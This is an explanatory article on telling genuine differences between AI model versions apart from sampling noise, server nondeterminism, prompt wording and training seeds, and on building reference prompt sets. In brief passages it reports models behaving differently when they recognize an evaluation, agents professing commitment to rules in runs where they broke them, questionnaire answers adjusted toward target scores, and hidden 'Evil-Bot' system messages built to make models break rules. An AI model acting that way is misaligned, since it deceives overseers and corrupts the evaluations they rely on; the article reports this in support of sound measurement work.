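# How to tell a real difference between AI model versions from sampling noise and prompt sensitivity

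## Why different answers need not mean a different model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their makers replace the models every few months, and users often notice, or believe they notice, that the assistant has changed, for example by becoming colder or quicker to agree. A *version* is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers that training produces), or the dated snapshot under which a provider serves those weights.

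You can learn little about whether two model versions differ by comparing one answer from each. The same version can give different answers to exactly the same input, which is called *sampling noise*. It can also behave differently when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning, which is called *prompt sensitivity*. Either effect can be large enough to be mistaken for a difference between versions.

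### How a model draws its words

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes how a model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes the context, meaning all the text so far, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the process repeats.

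*Temperature* controls how evenly the probabilities spread. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models. When models named travel destinations in six settings, the spread of their answers grew with temperature in all six.

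One unlikely draw can change the rest of an answer, because every later token depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the *seed*. Reusing the seed with the same weights, context, decoder settings and arithmetic reproduces the same answer. This is useful for debugging but can mislead in a comparison, because a fixed seed repeats a single draw from the version's distribution of possible answers.

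The context usually includes text that the user never typed. A *system message* is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the deployer, the company that builds a product on the model. Adding "Be brief" or "be encouraging" to a system message can change the tone of every reply without changing the weights. Professional testers also differ in what they put in the context. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The libraries used different question templates and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1, and one chose its system message based on the model being tested.

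### Temperature zero on a shared server

At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding. The same input should then give the same output every time, but on most commercial services it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on traffic. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores, and when two tokens almost tie, this can change which one scores higher.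 "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" points out that the same calculation on the same batch gives bit-for-bit identical results, and so rejects the more usual explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of Qwen3, a large open model, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

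In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of models that carry out clinical tasks, greedy decoding was perfectly repeatable when requests ran one at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one distinct completion in 20 tries. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of processors also alters greedy outputs, most of all in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

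Much of this variation is harmless for a study of character. Queens is in New York City, and the eight odd completions are no warmer or ruder than the rest. The more serious worry is that a change in the service can look like a change of version. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that temperature 0 fixes the sampling rule but not the arithmetic, and warns that a provider may serve one model name at several numerical precisions, so a switch halfway through a study would be indistinguishable from a real effect. The weights may change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, and that OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" field with its answers to help customers track such changes.

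### How much the wording matters

Early evidence showed that changing only a prompt's layout can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the punctuation after labels, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. It tried ten layouts for each task and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A wider search on GPT-3.5 found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

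Layout could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the other ahead by at least two points. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so luck in the choice of questions was unlikely to explain either one.

Those models dated from 2023, and most were small by later standards. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, again with small open models, and found that one of them, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99% on the same test depending on the prompt. The 1% is suspicious because the test offers four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. The prompts varied the position of the correct option, among other things, and a model that strongly favored one position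 would produce such a range without any change in its underlying ability.

Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in early studies may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when an automatic rule compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a judge model (a language model that scores other models' responses) instead read the written answers and decided whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rule had been marking good answers in an unexpected form as wrong.

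Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the same fault by running a set of arithmetic problems once and scoring those outputs with three rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on the rule.

Better scoring does not remove all prompt sensitivity. In Hua and colleagues' human check, people marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. An average can hold steady while many single answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Larger models vary too. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3 and two others on many rewordings that kept the meaning, and the models' score ranges overlapped so much that there was often no clear winner.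 Epoch AI is less concerned about recent reasoning models on simple tests. It found that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond across several prompts and temperatures, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, and repeated runs under one setting varied about as much.

All these results concern answers that are right or wrong. They don't measure how much rewording a prompt changes a model's warmth or readiness to disagree, and it would be rash to assume the effect is smaller for those traits.

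### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the first version of the paper, each snapshot was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

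In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors), the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". On a test made only of primes, a change in the habitual answer looks like a total loss of ability. They found no evidence that the model had lost any ability.

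Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023 and used 500 primes and 500 composites. The widely quoted fall from 84% to 51% comes from this edition. Its breakdown of the answers gives, by simple division:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

On a balanced test, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and the June snapshot gave the same answer almost every time. The size of the "decline" therefore depends on the share of primes in the test. If fewer than about 24% of the numbers were prime, the June snapshot would score higher than the March one. Only about 11% of the whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, the test's range, are prime. For a random draw from that range, the rates in the table imply scores of roughly 73% for March and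 89% for June, so the headline result would have been an improvement.

The March figure of 70.4% on composites may be compatible with the claim that this snapshot nearly always answered "prime", because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of the composites in that range are even, which is clear from the last digit. AI as Normal Technology used products of two primes, both above 30. The results are consistent if the March snapshot recognized the easy composites and called most of the others prime.

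The model's behaviour had still changed. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33. The difference between versions therefore depended on the prompt, which a test using only one prompt cannot reveal. Neither text establishes whether the June snapshot could still have worked through the steps under a different instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor had a good general reason, but no measurement, to support the view that it probably could: abilities come mostly from the long and costly first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for an update, while cheaper later training alters behaviour.

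In the paper's programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks. After the researchers removed the non-code text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%.

Chance cannot explain all the changes in the study. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. By comparison, 2.8% differed between two runs of the March snapshot, and 7.0% between two runs of the June snapshot. These small reruns are some of the paper's best evidence, but the prime-number result that made the news had no comparable check.

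### Version, prompt or chance

In an invented example, an assistant moves from version A to version B, and its "correction score" falls from 6.2 to 5.8. This score measures how plainly the assistant corrects a user's mistake, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is a trait score, which is a number for one aspect of character averaged over many responses.

The fall may come from the version, in which case B corrects mistakes less plainly than A across the requests people really send. It may instead come from the prompts. The test questions might use a phrasing that makes A blunter, and the same questions reworded would show no fall, or a rise. The deployer might also have rewritten the system message on the day of the switch. Or the fall may be due to chance, and a second run of A would also have scored 5.8.

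These explanations can all be partly true at once, and the two averages alone are not enough to separate them. That requires running A again and asking both versions the same questions in different words.

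## Stating what is compared and what the claim covers

The sentence "the new version corrects people less plainly" can mean several things, and each needs different data. A tester therefore has to choose one meaning before collecting answers, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever comparison happened to show the largest change.

### Weights, endpoint or agent

A model's name can refer to the weights alone, an endpoint or an agent. If the model is open, anyone can download the weights and choose the settings for running them. An endpoint is the address at which a provider runs the weights for customers, who may be unable to see the settings. An agent is a model together with a lasting persona description, stored memories and rules.

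Endpoint settings can change an assistant's manner even when the weights stay the same. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting providers that substitute one model for another, describes endpoints that store weights at roughly 4-bit precision, insert their own system message or ignore the temperature the customer requests. One developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which pushes answers towards new words by lowering the score of every token that has already appeared.

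*AgentProv* (2026) looked for hidden text by counting tokens. Providers report how many tokens they processed, so a steady surplus over the tester's own count means the provider added something. Five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, had a surplus. In three of the five, the surplus was only about one token, which is too short to hold much of an instruction and may be a formatting marker.

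Weights can also change with little visible effect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical tests for detecting when a provider secretly swaps a model for a less precise copy. None reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. Yet all the hidden system messages in the study were reliably detectable, although the weights had not changed. Those messages had names like "Evil-Bot" and were designed to make the model break its rules, so an ordinary instruction about tone would probably be harder to detect.

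Models with quite different weights can have a similar character. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained several models on the same written description of a loving persona, then ranked the traits each model preferred to express. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose to 0.87, where 1 means an identical order.

The opposite case is an agent that keeps its persona and memories while its model changes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same files, which described a rule-abiding office assistant and recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure. Each agent went through 96 workplace scenarios five times, and a user challenged its decision each time. The agents kept to the rules in 93.8% of runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, 94.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 97.1% with Gemma4-31B. In a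 second session with the same model and files, these rates changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues point out that a company can be right that the new model performs well and that its persona files help, but still be wrong that its agent will behave as before. Asking the agent can't replace testing it, because every agent professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The three models in the study come from different makers, so successive versions from one maker may differ less.

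What to test depends on who wants to know. Users use the whole service, so a company worried about its users should test the endpoint with its real system message. A researcher who wants to attribute a change to the weights has to keep every other setting the same, which is only fully possible with open weights. For a closed model, the researcher can describe what the endpoint did on certain dates, and a change in the weights is the most likely of several explanations for any difference.

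### One system message or system messages in general

Statisticians distinguish fixed conditions from random ones. Fixed conditions are the specific ones a claim names, and the claim applies only to them. Random conditions are a sample from a larger set, and the claim applies to the whole set, so variation within the sample counts as error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random because the tester could just as well have used others. He treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately and there is no natural population to draw them from.

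A system message can be either. In the invented example, suppose that the company measured its averages of 6.2 for version A and 5.8 for version B under the one system message it deploys. It could then make either of these claims:

> Under our system message, version B scores 0.4 points lower than version A on how plainly it corrects users' mistakes, averaged over the kinds of request our users send.

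> Under the system messages that deployers generally write, version B corrects users' mistakes less plainly than version A.

The system message is fixed for the first claim, so testing others would add nothing. The company still needs many user requests, because those are a sample. The second claim requires testing many system messages, and ten thousand more answers under the company's own message would not help support it.

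Suppose the company now tries four more system messages (these results are also invented). The score falls by 0.9 and 0.1 under two of them and rises by 0.3 and 0.6 under the other two. Across all five messages, the score falls by 0.1 on average, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.6. These results don't affect the first claim, but they don't support the second.

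Real comparisons can reverse in this way. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Gemma followed the rules more often than the other two models when the persona files were included, but its rate without them was 91.2%, the lowest of the three. The claim that Gemma is the most compliant should therefore be limited to tests with those files.

The layout of a question can matter as much. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open models on survey questions paired with the answers that most Democrats or most Republicans had given. Models trained on more Democratic answers gave more Democratic answers with the usual layout, but usually gave fewer when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The models had partly learned to favour certain option numbers, so a result from one layout is weak evidence of political leaning in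 general.

Treating a random condition as fixed makes results look more certain than they are. In one of Messing's tests, in which models rated the ideology of texts, 95% intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge model contained the true value only 49% of the time. Collecting more texts makes the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around the value for one particular prompt and judge model.

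One weakness of claims about system messages in general is that nobody has a list of all system messages to sample from. Testers usually write a few themselves or ask a model to. Messing had a model write his prompt variants, and he warns that they may be too similar, which would understate the effect of wording. Anyone making a general claim should say where the system messages came from.

### Different, importantly different or alike

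The weakest claim is that some difference exists. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests this by checking whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. It compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the published weights and flagged 11 as different, for under $1 per audit. A flag does not show that any customer would notice the difference. Almost any change to the weights shifts some probabilities a little, so a large enough sample will nearly always reveal a difference between two versions.

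A stronger claim is that the difference is large enough to matter. To support it, the whole confidence interval has to lie beyond the *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. The tester also sets this margin at this stage. To support a claim that two versions are alike, the whole interval has to lie between the negative and positive margin.

Failing to find a difference between two versions does not show that they are alike. Kang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.7 points between GLM and DeepSeek, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.5, and concluded that swapping one for the other preserved the agent's identity. But the interval includes gaps larger than the 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma, which they counted as a real change, so their data do not settle whether GLM and DeepSeek differ.

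*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) provides the right kind of evidence for claiming that models are alike, though it covers how well they predict text, not their character. The study compared five designs for a small language model, training each three times. With a margin of 0.03 on the measure of prediction error, all ten pairs of designs passed a test for equivalence, even though six of them also differed detectably. Two models can therefore be measurably different and still alike for a given purpose. The result depends heavily on the margin, since the largest gap was 0.023 and that pair could not have passed with a margin of 0.02.

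### The average or the spread

A claim about a trait score should also say whether it concerns the average or how much the scores vary. Suppose that, unlike in the running example, B had averaged 6.2 as A did, but A's answers all scored between 5 and 7 while half of B's scored 9.4 and half scored 3.0. The averages would show no change, but users would find B sometimes blunt and sometimes evasive, and someone with a dangerous misunderstanding about medicine might get an evasive answer. If the company is worried about such cases, it should compare the share of each version's answers that score below some minimum.

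Models with similar averages can also differ in how easily a prompt shifts their answers. Liu and colleagues compared two groups of models that both ended up leaning Republican, with fewer than 40% of their partisan answers matching the Democratic majority. One group had leaned Republican since the first stage of training, and the other had been neutral at that stage. A prompt intervention called Override flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. A test without such prompts would have shown little difference between the two groups.

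### What one release says about a training method

Even if B really does correct people less plainly than A, comparing the two versions cannot establish that the new training data is the cause. A seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, just as it does when a model generates text. Each released version is therefore one of many that the same method could have produced.

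In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training with two other seeds, changing nothing else. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This spread was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

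They also worked out how many training runs per method a fair comparison would need. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to be detected, the number is about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are rough because $\sigma$ was estimated from only three runs. Its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per method.

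Some behaviour varied less than accuracy. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers missing the final line that the prompt requested was 10%, 41% and 3%. When test scores change with the seed, a tester can't assume that behaviour will stay the same.

Two studies measured something closer to character. Liu and colleagues repeated their political training with three seeds and scored each model from 0 to 1 by how often it sided with Democrats. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. At the upper end, a gap of 0.1 between two runs of the same method would not be surprising. If the invented correction score varied as much relative to its scale, its standard deviation would be between about 0.1 and 0.8 points, and a fall of 0.4 might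 be due only to chance in one training run.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases in judgement, such as giving a higher figure after a question that mentions a high number. They trained two models with three seeds each. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The biases averaged over seeds correlated with those of the two models' original releases at 0.49 and 0.59. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, though Itzhak and colleagues call both correlations strong.

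In all three studies, the seed affected only the later stages of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty complete runs of the long first stage, using very small models, and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that runs of larger models drifted apart and then became more alike again, while runs of the smallest models did not become more alike again. This is some reason to hope that the largest commercial models vary less. But the model in the Greek experiment had 36 billion parameters and still varied widely after a short final stage of training.

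Retraining a large model is expensive, and many researchers train each configuration only once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures how further training changes a model's harmful behaviours, used one training run per configuration and acknowledges that its intervals therefore leave out variation between seeds. The company in the invented example can limit its claim in the same way. Its users talk to the B it released, so it can report that B corrects mistakes less plainly than A without retraining either model. To say that the new training data caused the difference, it would have to train several models with the new data and several with the old.

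## Building a fixed set of reference prompts

The company in the invented example has settled on a claim about its own system message and its users' requests. If it wrote new prompts for each release, a change in the scores might come from the prompts rather than the model. So it needs a *reference prompt set*, a fixed collection of prompts and system messages that it runs on every version it compares.

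To build a fixed set of reference prompts, the company lists the traits it cares about, then writes or samples situations that can reveal each trait. It words each situation in several ways and combines every wording with several system messages. After a pilot, it discards the prompts that don't work, then freezes and archives the rest.

### Situations and wordings

A trait can only show in a situation that leaves room for it. A request for a cake recipe reveals nothing about readiness to correct people, because the user hasn't made a mistake. For the correction score, the company might write these situations (all invented):

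- A user wants help with a speech and mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- A user is proud of a business plan in which the costs don't add up.
- A user has misread the dose on a packet of medicine.
- A user insists on a wrong date after the assistant has given the right one.

The situations differ in how much the mistake matters and how attached the user is to it. With only the Sydney example, the company would miss a version that is less direct in correcting users who are invested in being right.

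Each situation then needs several wordings that ask for the same thing. "Please check my speech for errors" is not a rewording of "Please make my speech funnier", because it invites a correction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same material with instructions that emphasized, for example, agreement or contradiction. They found that prompts can push judgements in a particular direction as well as make them vary. Someone who didn't write the prompts should therefore check that the wordings all ask for the same thing.

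A company that tests only the first wording that comes to mind may favor one model version by chance. For their *DOVE* dataset, Habba and colleagues varied five features of multiple-choice prompts, including the phrasing of the instruction (13 options) and the order of the answers (six options), which allowed 6,552 variants of each question. With the original wording, the model Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its average over all wordings in 35 of 57 subject areas.

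Testing every combination of features lets a researcher measure the effect of one while averaging over the rest, but *DOVE* took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The company can use far less processor time because open conversation has no option letters or separators to vary. The number of situations and wordings it needs depends on how much the answers vary, which it has not yet measured.

A sentence that only introduces a question is still part of the prompt. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's manner changes over long coding sessions, and began each question by asking the model to set the coding aside. They scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that the model kept to an assistant's usual reserve, for example by disclaiming personal preferences. Late in one session, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about its favourite programming language averaged 0.3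 with the introductory sentence and 1.2 without it. Over five questions, the averages were closer (0.66 and 0.92).

The set should also include a few control questions whose answers don't depend on the model's character. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models for facts such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France, and 21 of them scored the same after a long session. The exception was DeepSeek V3, whose provider returned some empty answers, so the control questions revealed a fault in the service.

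### Choosing the system messages

The company should run every wording with no system message, with the system message it deploys, and with several others that a deployer might plausibly write. Runs with no system message show how the endpoint responds by default, although the provider may still insert hidden text. Runs with the deployed message support the company's claim about its own service, and runs with the others support claims about deployers in general. The company should report these results separately, because an average over all of them would not describe any real service.

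The other messages should differ in ways that could affect the trait. One might ask for encouragement, another for strict accuracy, and a third might set the model up as a maths tutor. If B followed instructions about tone more closely than A, it would be gentler than A under the encouraging message and blunter under the strict one. A test with only one of those two messages would show only one of these differences.

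The position of an instruction also matters. Ding and colleagues reminded four Claude models that they were AI assistants without preferences, either in the system message or in a recent user message. All four scored higher with the reminder in the user message. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, scoring 3.00 with the reminder in the user message and 2.57 with it in the system message. The archive therefore has to record where each piece of text goes.

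The combinations add up quickly. Forty situations in three wordings under six system messages make 720 inputs per version, before any repetition.

### Sampling real conversations

Real conversations are the most direct way to represent what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and estimated how often the model misbehaved. They compared these estimates with the rates in the newer model's conversations after its release. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases.

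The size of a change was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than a no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. Using web search as a calculator was 21 times as common after release as the replay had predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live service.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they seldom look like tests. Models sometimes recognize an evaluation and behave differently. In the replays, they showed signs of this about as often as in live use and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

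A sample of traffic still has gaps. Williams and colleagues had to leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. A random sample also includes few examples of rare situations. If one conversation in fifty contains a user's mistake, a thousand conversations include only about twenty chances to see a correction. The company can search for more conversations with mistakes, but it should select them using only the user's words. If it selected conversations in which A had corrected someone badly, B would seem better than it is.

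A replayed conversation also contains the old version's replies, and the new version may imitate their tone. In the OpenAI study, older conversations caused less error than the imperfect test setup, but the study counted misbehaviour and did not measure warmth or bluntness.

### Asking a model about itself

A questionnaire takes few resources to run and is easy to score. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires with 157 items in total. The answers produced scores on 20 dimensions, such as agreeableness, fairness and dominance. Each model completed every questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese.

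Answers from different runs of the same model were more alike than answers from different models. Classifiers trained on four of the five runs correctly identified the model that produced the remaining run in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Shao and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different prompt, changing "You are now completing" to "Please complete the following" and "decide how accurately" to "indicate how accurately". Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and its smaller variant. They changed more for other models, in some cases mainly in one language. The questionnaire on moral values was the most sensitive. But the researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so they acknowledge that some of the difference may come from changes in the services. The company can avoid this problem by alternating its wordings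 within the same few days.

A model's self-descriptions can be repeatable but inaccurate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' self-reported traits with their choices in behavioural tasks and found no consistent relationship. The questions may have been too general. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) is a stricter test because it turned the questionnaire statements themselves into practical scenarios. Across 25 models, self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. The office agents that Kang and colleagues tested also professed commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which they broke them.

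*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is less dismissive. It points out that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, and it describes questionnaire answers and task behaviour as agreeing only in some cases. Its experiments use four tasks and 11 models to compare questions about specific behaviour with questions about broad traits, and shared sessions with separate ones. Separate sessions are the relevant case for the company because its users never see the questionnaire.

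Models have also learned the tests in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used questionnaires, and found that the models could recall items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A new version might describe itself as more agreeable only because it has learned more about the questionnaire.

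Two models with similar questionnaire profiles can still behave differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most similar profiles in Shao and colleagues' study, but when Ding and colleagues asked them about their tastes in coding after a stretch of meaningless text, Haiku averaged 2.23 for reserve and Sonnet 1.47. The studies measured different traits, so they don't contradict each other. The company can use a questionnaire as a quick check for whether something has changed, but it should base the correction score on actual corrections.

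### Constructing dilemmas

Invented dilemmas can test behaviour that ordinary conversations rarely bring out. The company could write a case in which a user has a dangerous misunderstanding and gets angry when corrected. Such cases show how a version behaves under pressure but not how often users will encounter that behaviour. They may also be so tidy that a model recognizes them as tests.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked models by how often a judge found a problem in their replies to public chat conversations. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed surprisingly well, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the 11 models in both. They suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality. Ranking models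 from several companies is also easier than separating two successive versions from one company.

The company therefore needs both sampled conversations, which show how much a change affects its users, and dilemmas, which cover rare but dangerous mistakes. It should score the two separately, because the number of dilemmas in the set is arbitrary and would affect a combined average.

### Which prompts to keep after the pilot

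A prompt that every version answers alike can't show how they differ. Suppose 60% of the prompts contain mistakes so blatant that versions A and B both correct them and score 10, while B scores one point lower than A on the rest, where there is room for doubt. B's average is only 0.4 points lower than A's, so someone who sees only the averages would underestimate how much worse B does on the difficult prompts.

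Ding and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether a short reminder would help a model follow formatting instructions after a long session. In their first attempt, all 900 answers were correct, with or without the reminder. They then wrote nine harder tasks and decided in advance to keep only those that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time in a pilot without the reminder. Four tasks met this criterion, and because the pilot never used the reminder, the selection could not favour tasks on which the reminder happened to work.

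The company can pilot on version A alone in the same way and drop prompts on which A's answers hardly vary. But this changes what the average describes, and the company's claim is about the requests users send. If 60% of those requests involve blatant mistakes, prompts with blatant mistakes must still count for 60% of the result. The company should also keep some prompts on which A scores 10 every time, because a future version may fail them.

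If a reference set keeps the prompts that best separated two earlier versions, the large differences measured on them will be partly due to luck. Suppose versions A and B do not differ, and chance alone gives the measured difference on each prompt a standard deviation of one point. If a company tests 200 prompts and keeps the 20 with the largest fall in score from A to B, those 20 will show an average fall of about 1.75 points. Fresh answers to the same 20 prompts would show no fall on average.

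Such a set can also miss the next change, because it tests what changed last time. Williams and colleagues compared their replayed conversations with real prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the same 13 cases, the replay gave the right direction 12 times and the collected prompts did so 7 times, about what chance would give. Prompts like these are useful for checking whether an old fault has returned, but they are poor evidence of how a version has changed overall.

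### Long conversations

Many users ask for something late in a conversation, when a model's manner may have shifted. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on a real coding session with 1,242 user messages. At 12 points they copied the most recent part of the conversation, asked a question in the copy and threw the copy away, so no question could influence a later one. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

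For 17 of the 23 models, the score for reserve was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session, on five questions about the model's tastes and experiences as a coder. A model that usually disclaimed preferences might now simply declare for Python. The full set had 25 questions, and the effect depended strongly on the topic. These are average falls for six models that had shifted clearly:

| Topic | Example | Fall in score (0 to 3) |
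|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the user | "Are we friends?" | 0.63 |
| Itself as a coder | "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" | 0.61 |
| Preferences | "What's your favorite book?" | 0.42 |
| Experiences | "What did you do yesterday?" | 0.40 |
| Identity | "What is your name?" | 0.09 |

The models' tone and expressed preferences shifted, but their answers to plain questions about identity barely changed. A company that checked a long conversation only by asking the assistant who it was would probably miss the shift.

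The size of the shift is uncertain. Ding and colleagues ran a larger test with 57 sessions and five judge models. The average shift ranged from a rise of 0.12 to a fall of 0.17, depending on the judge. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most.

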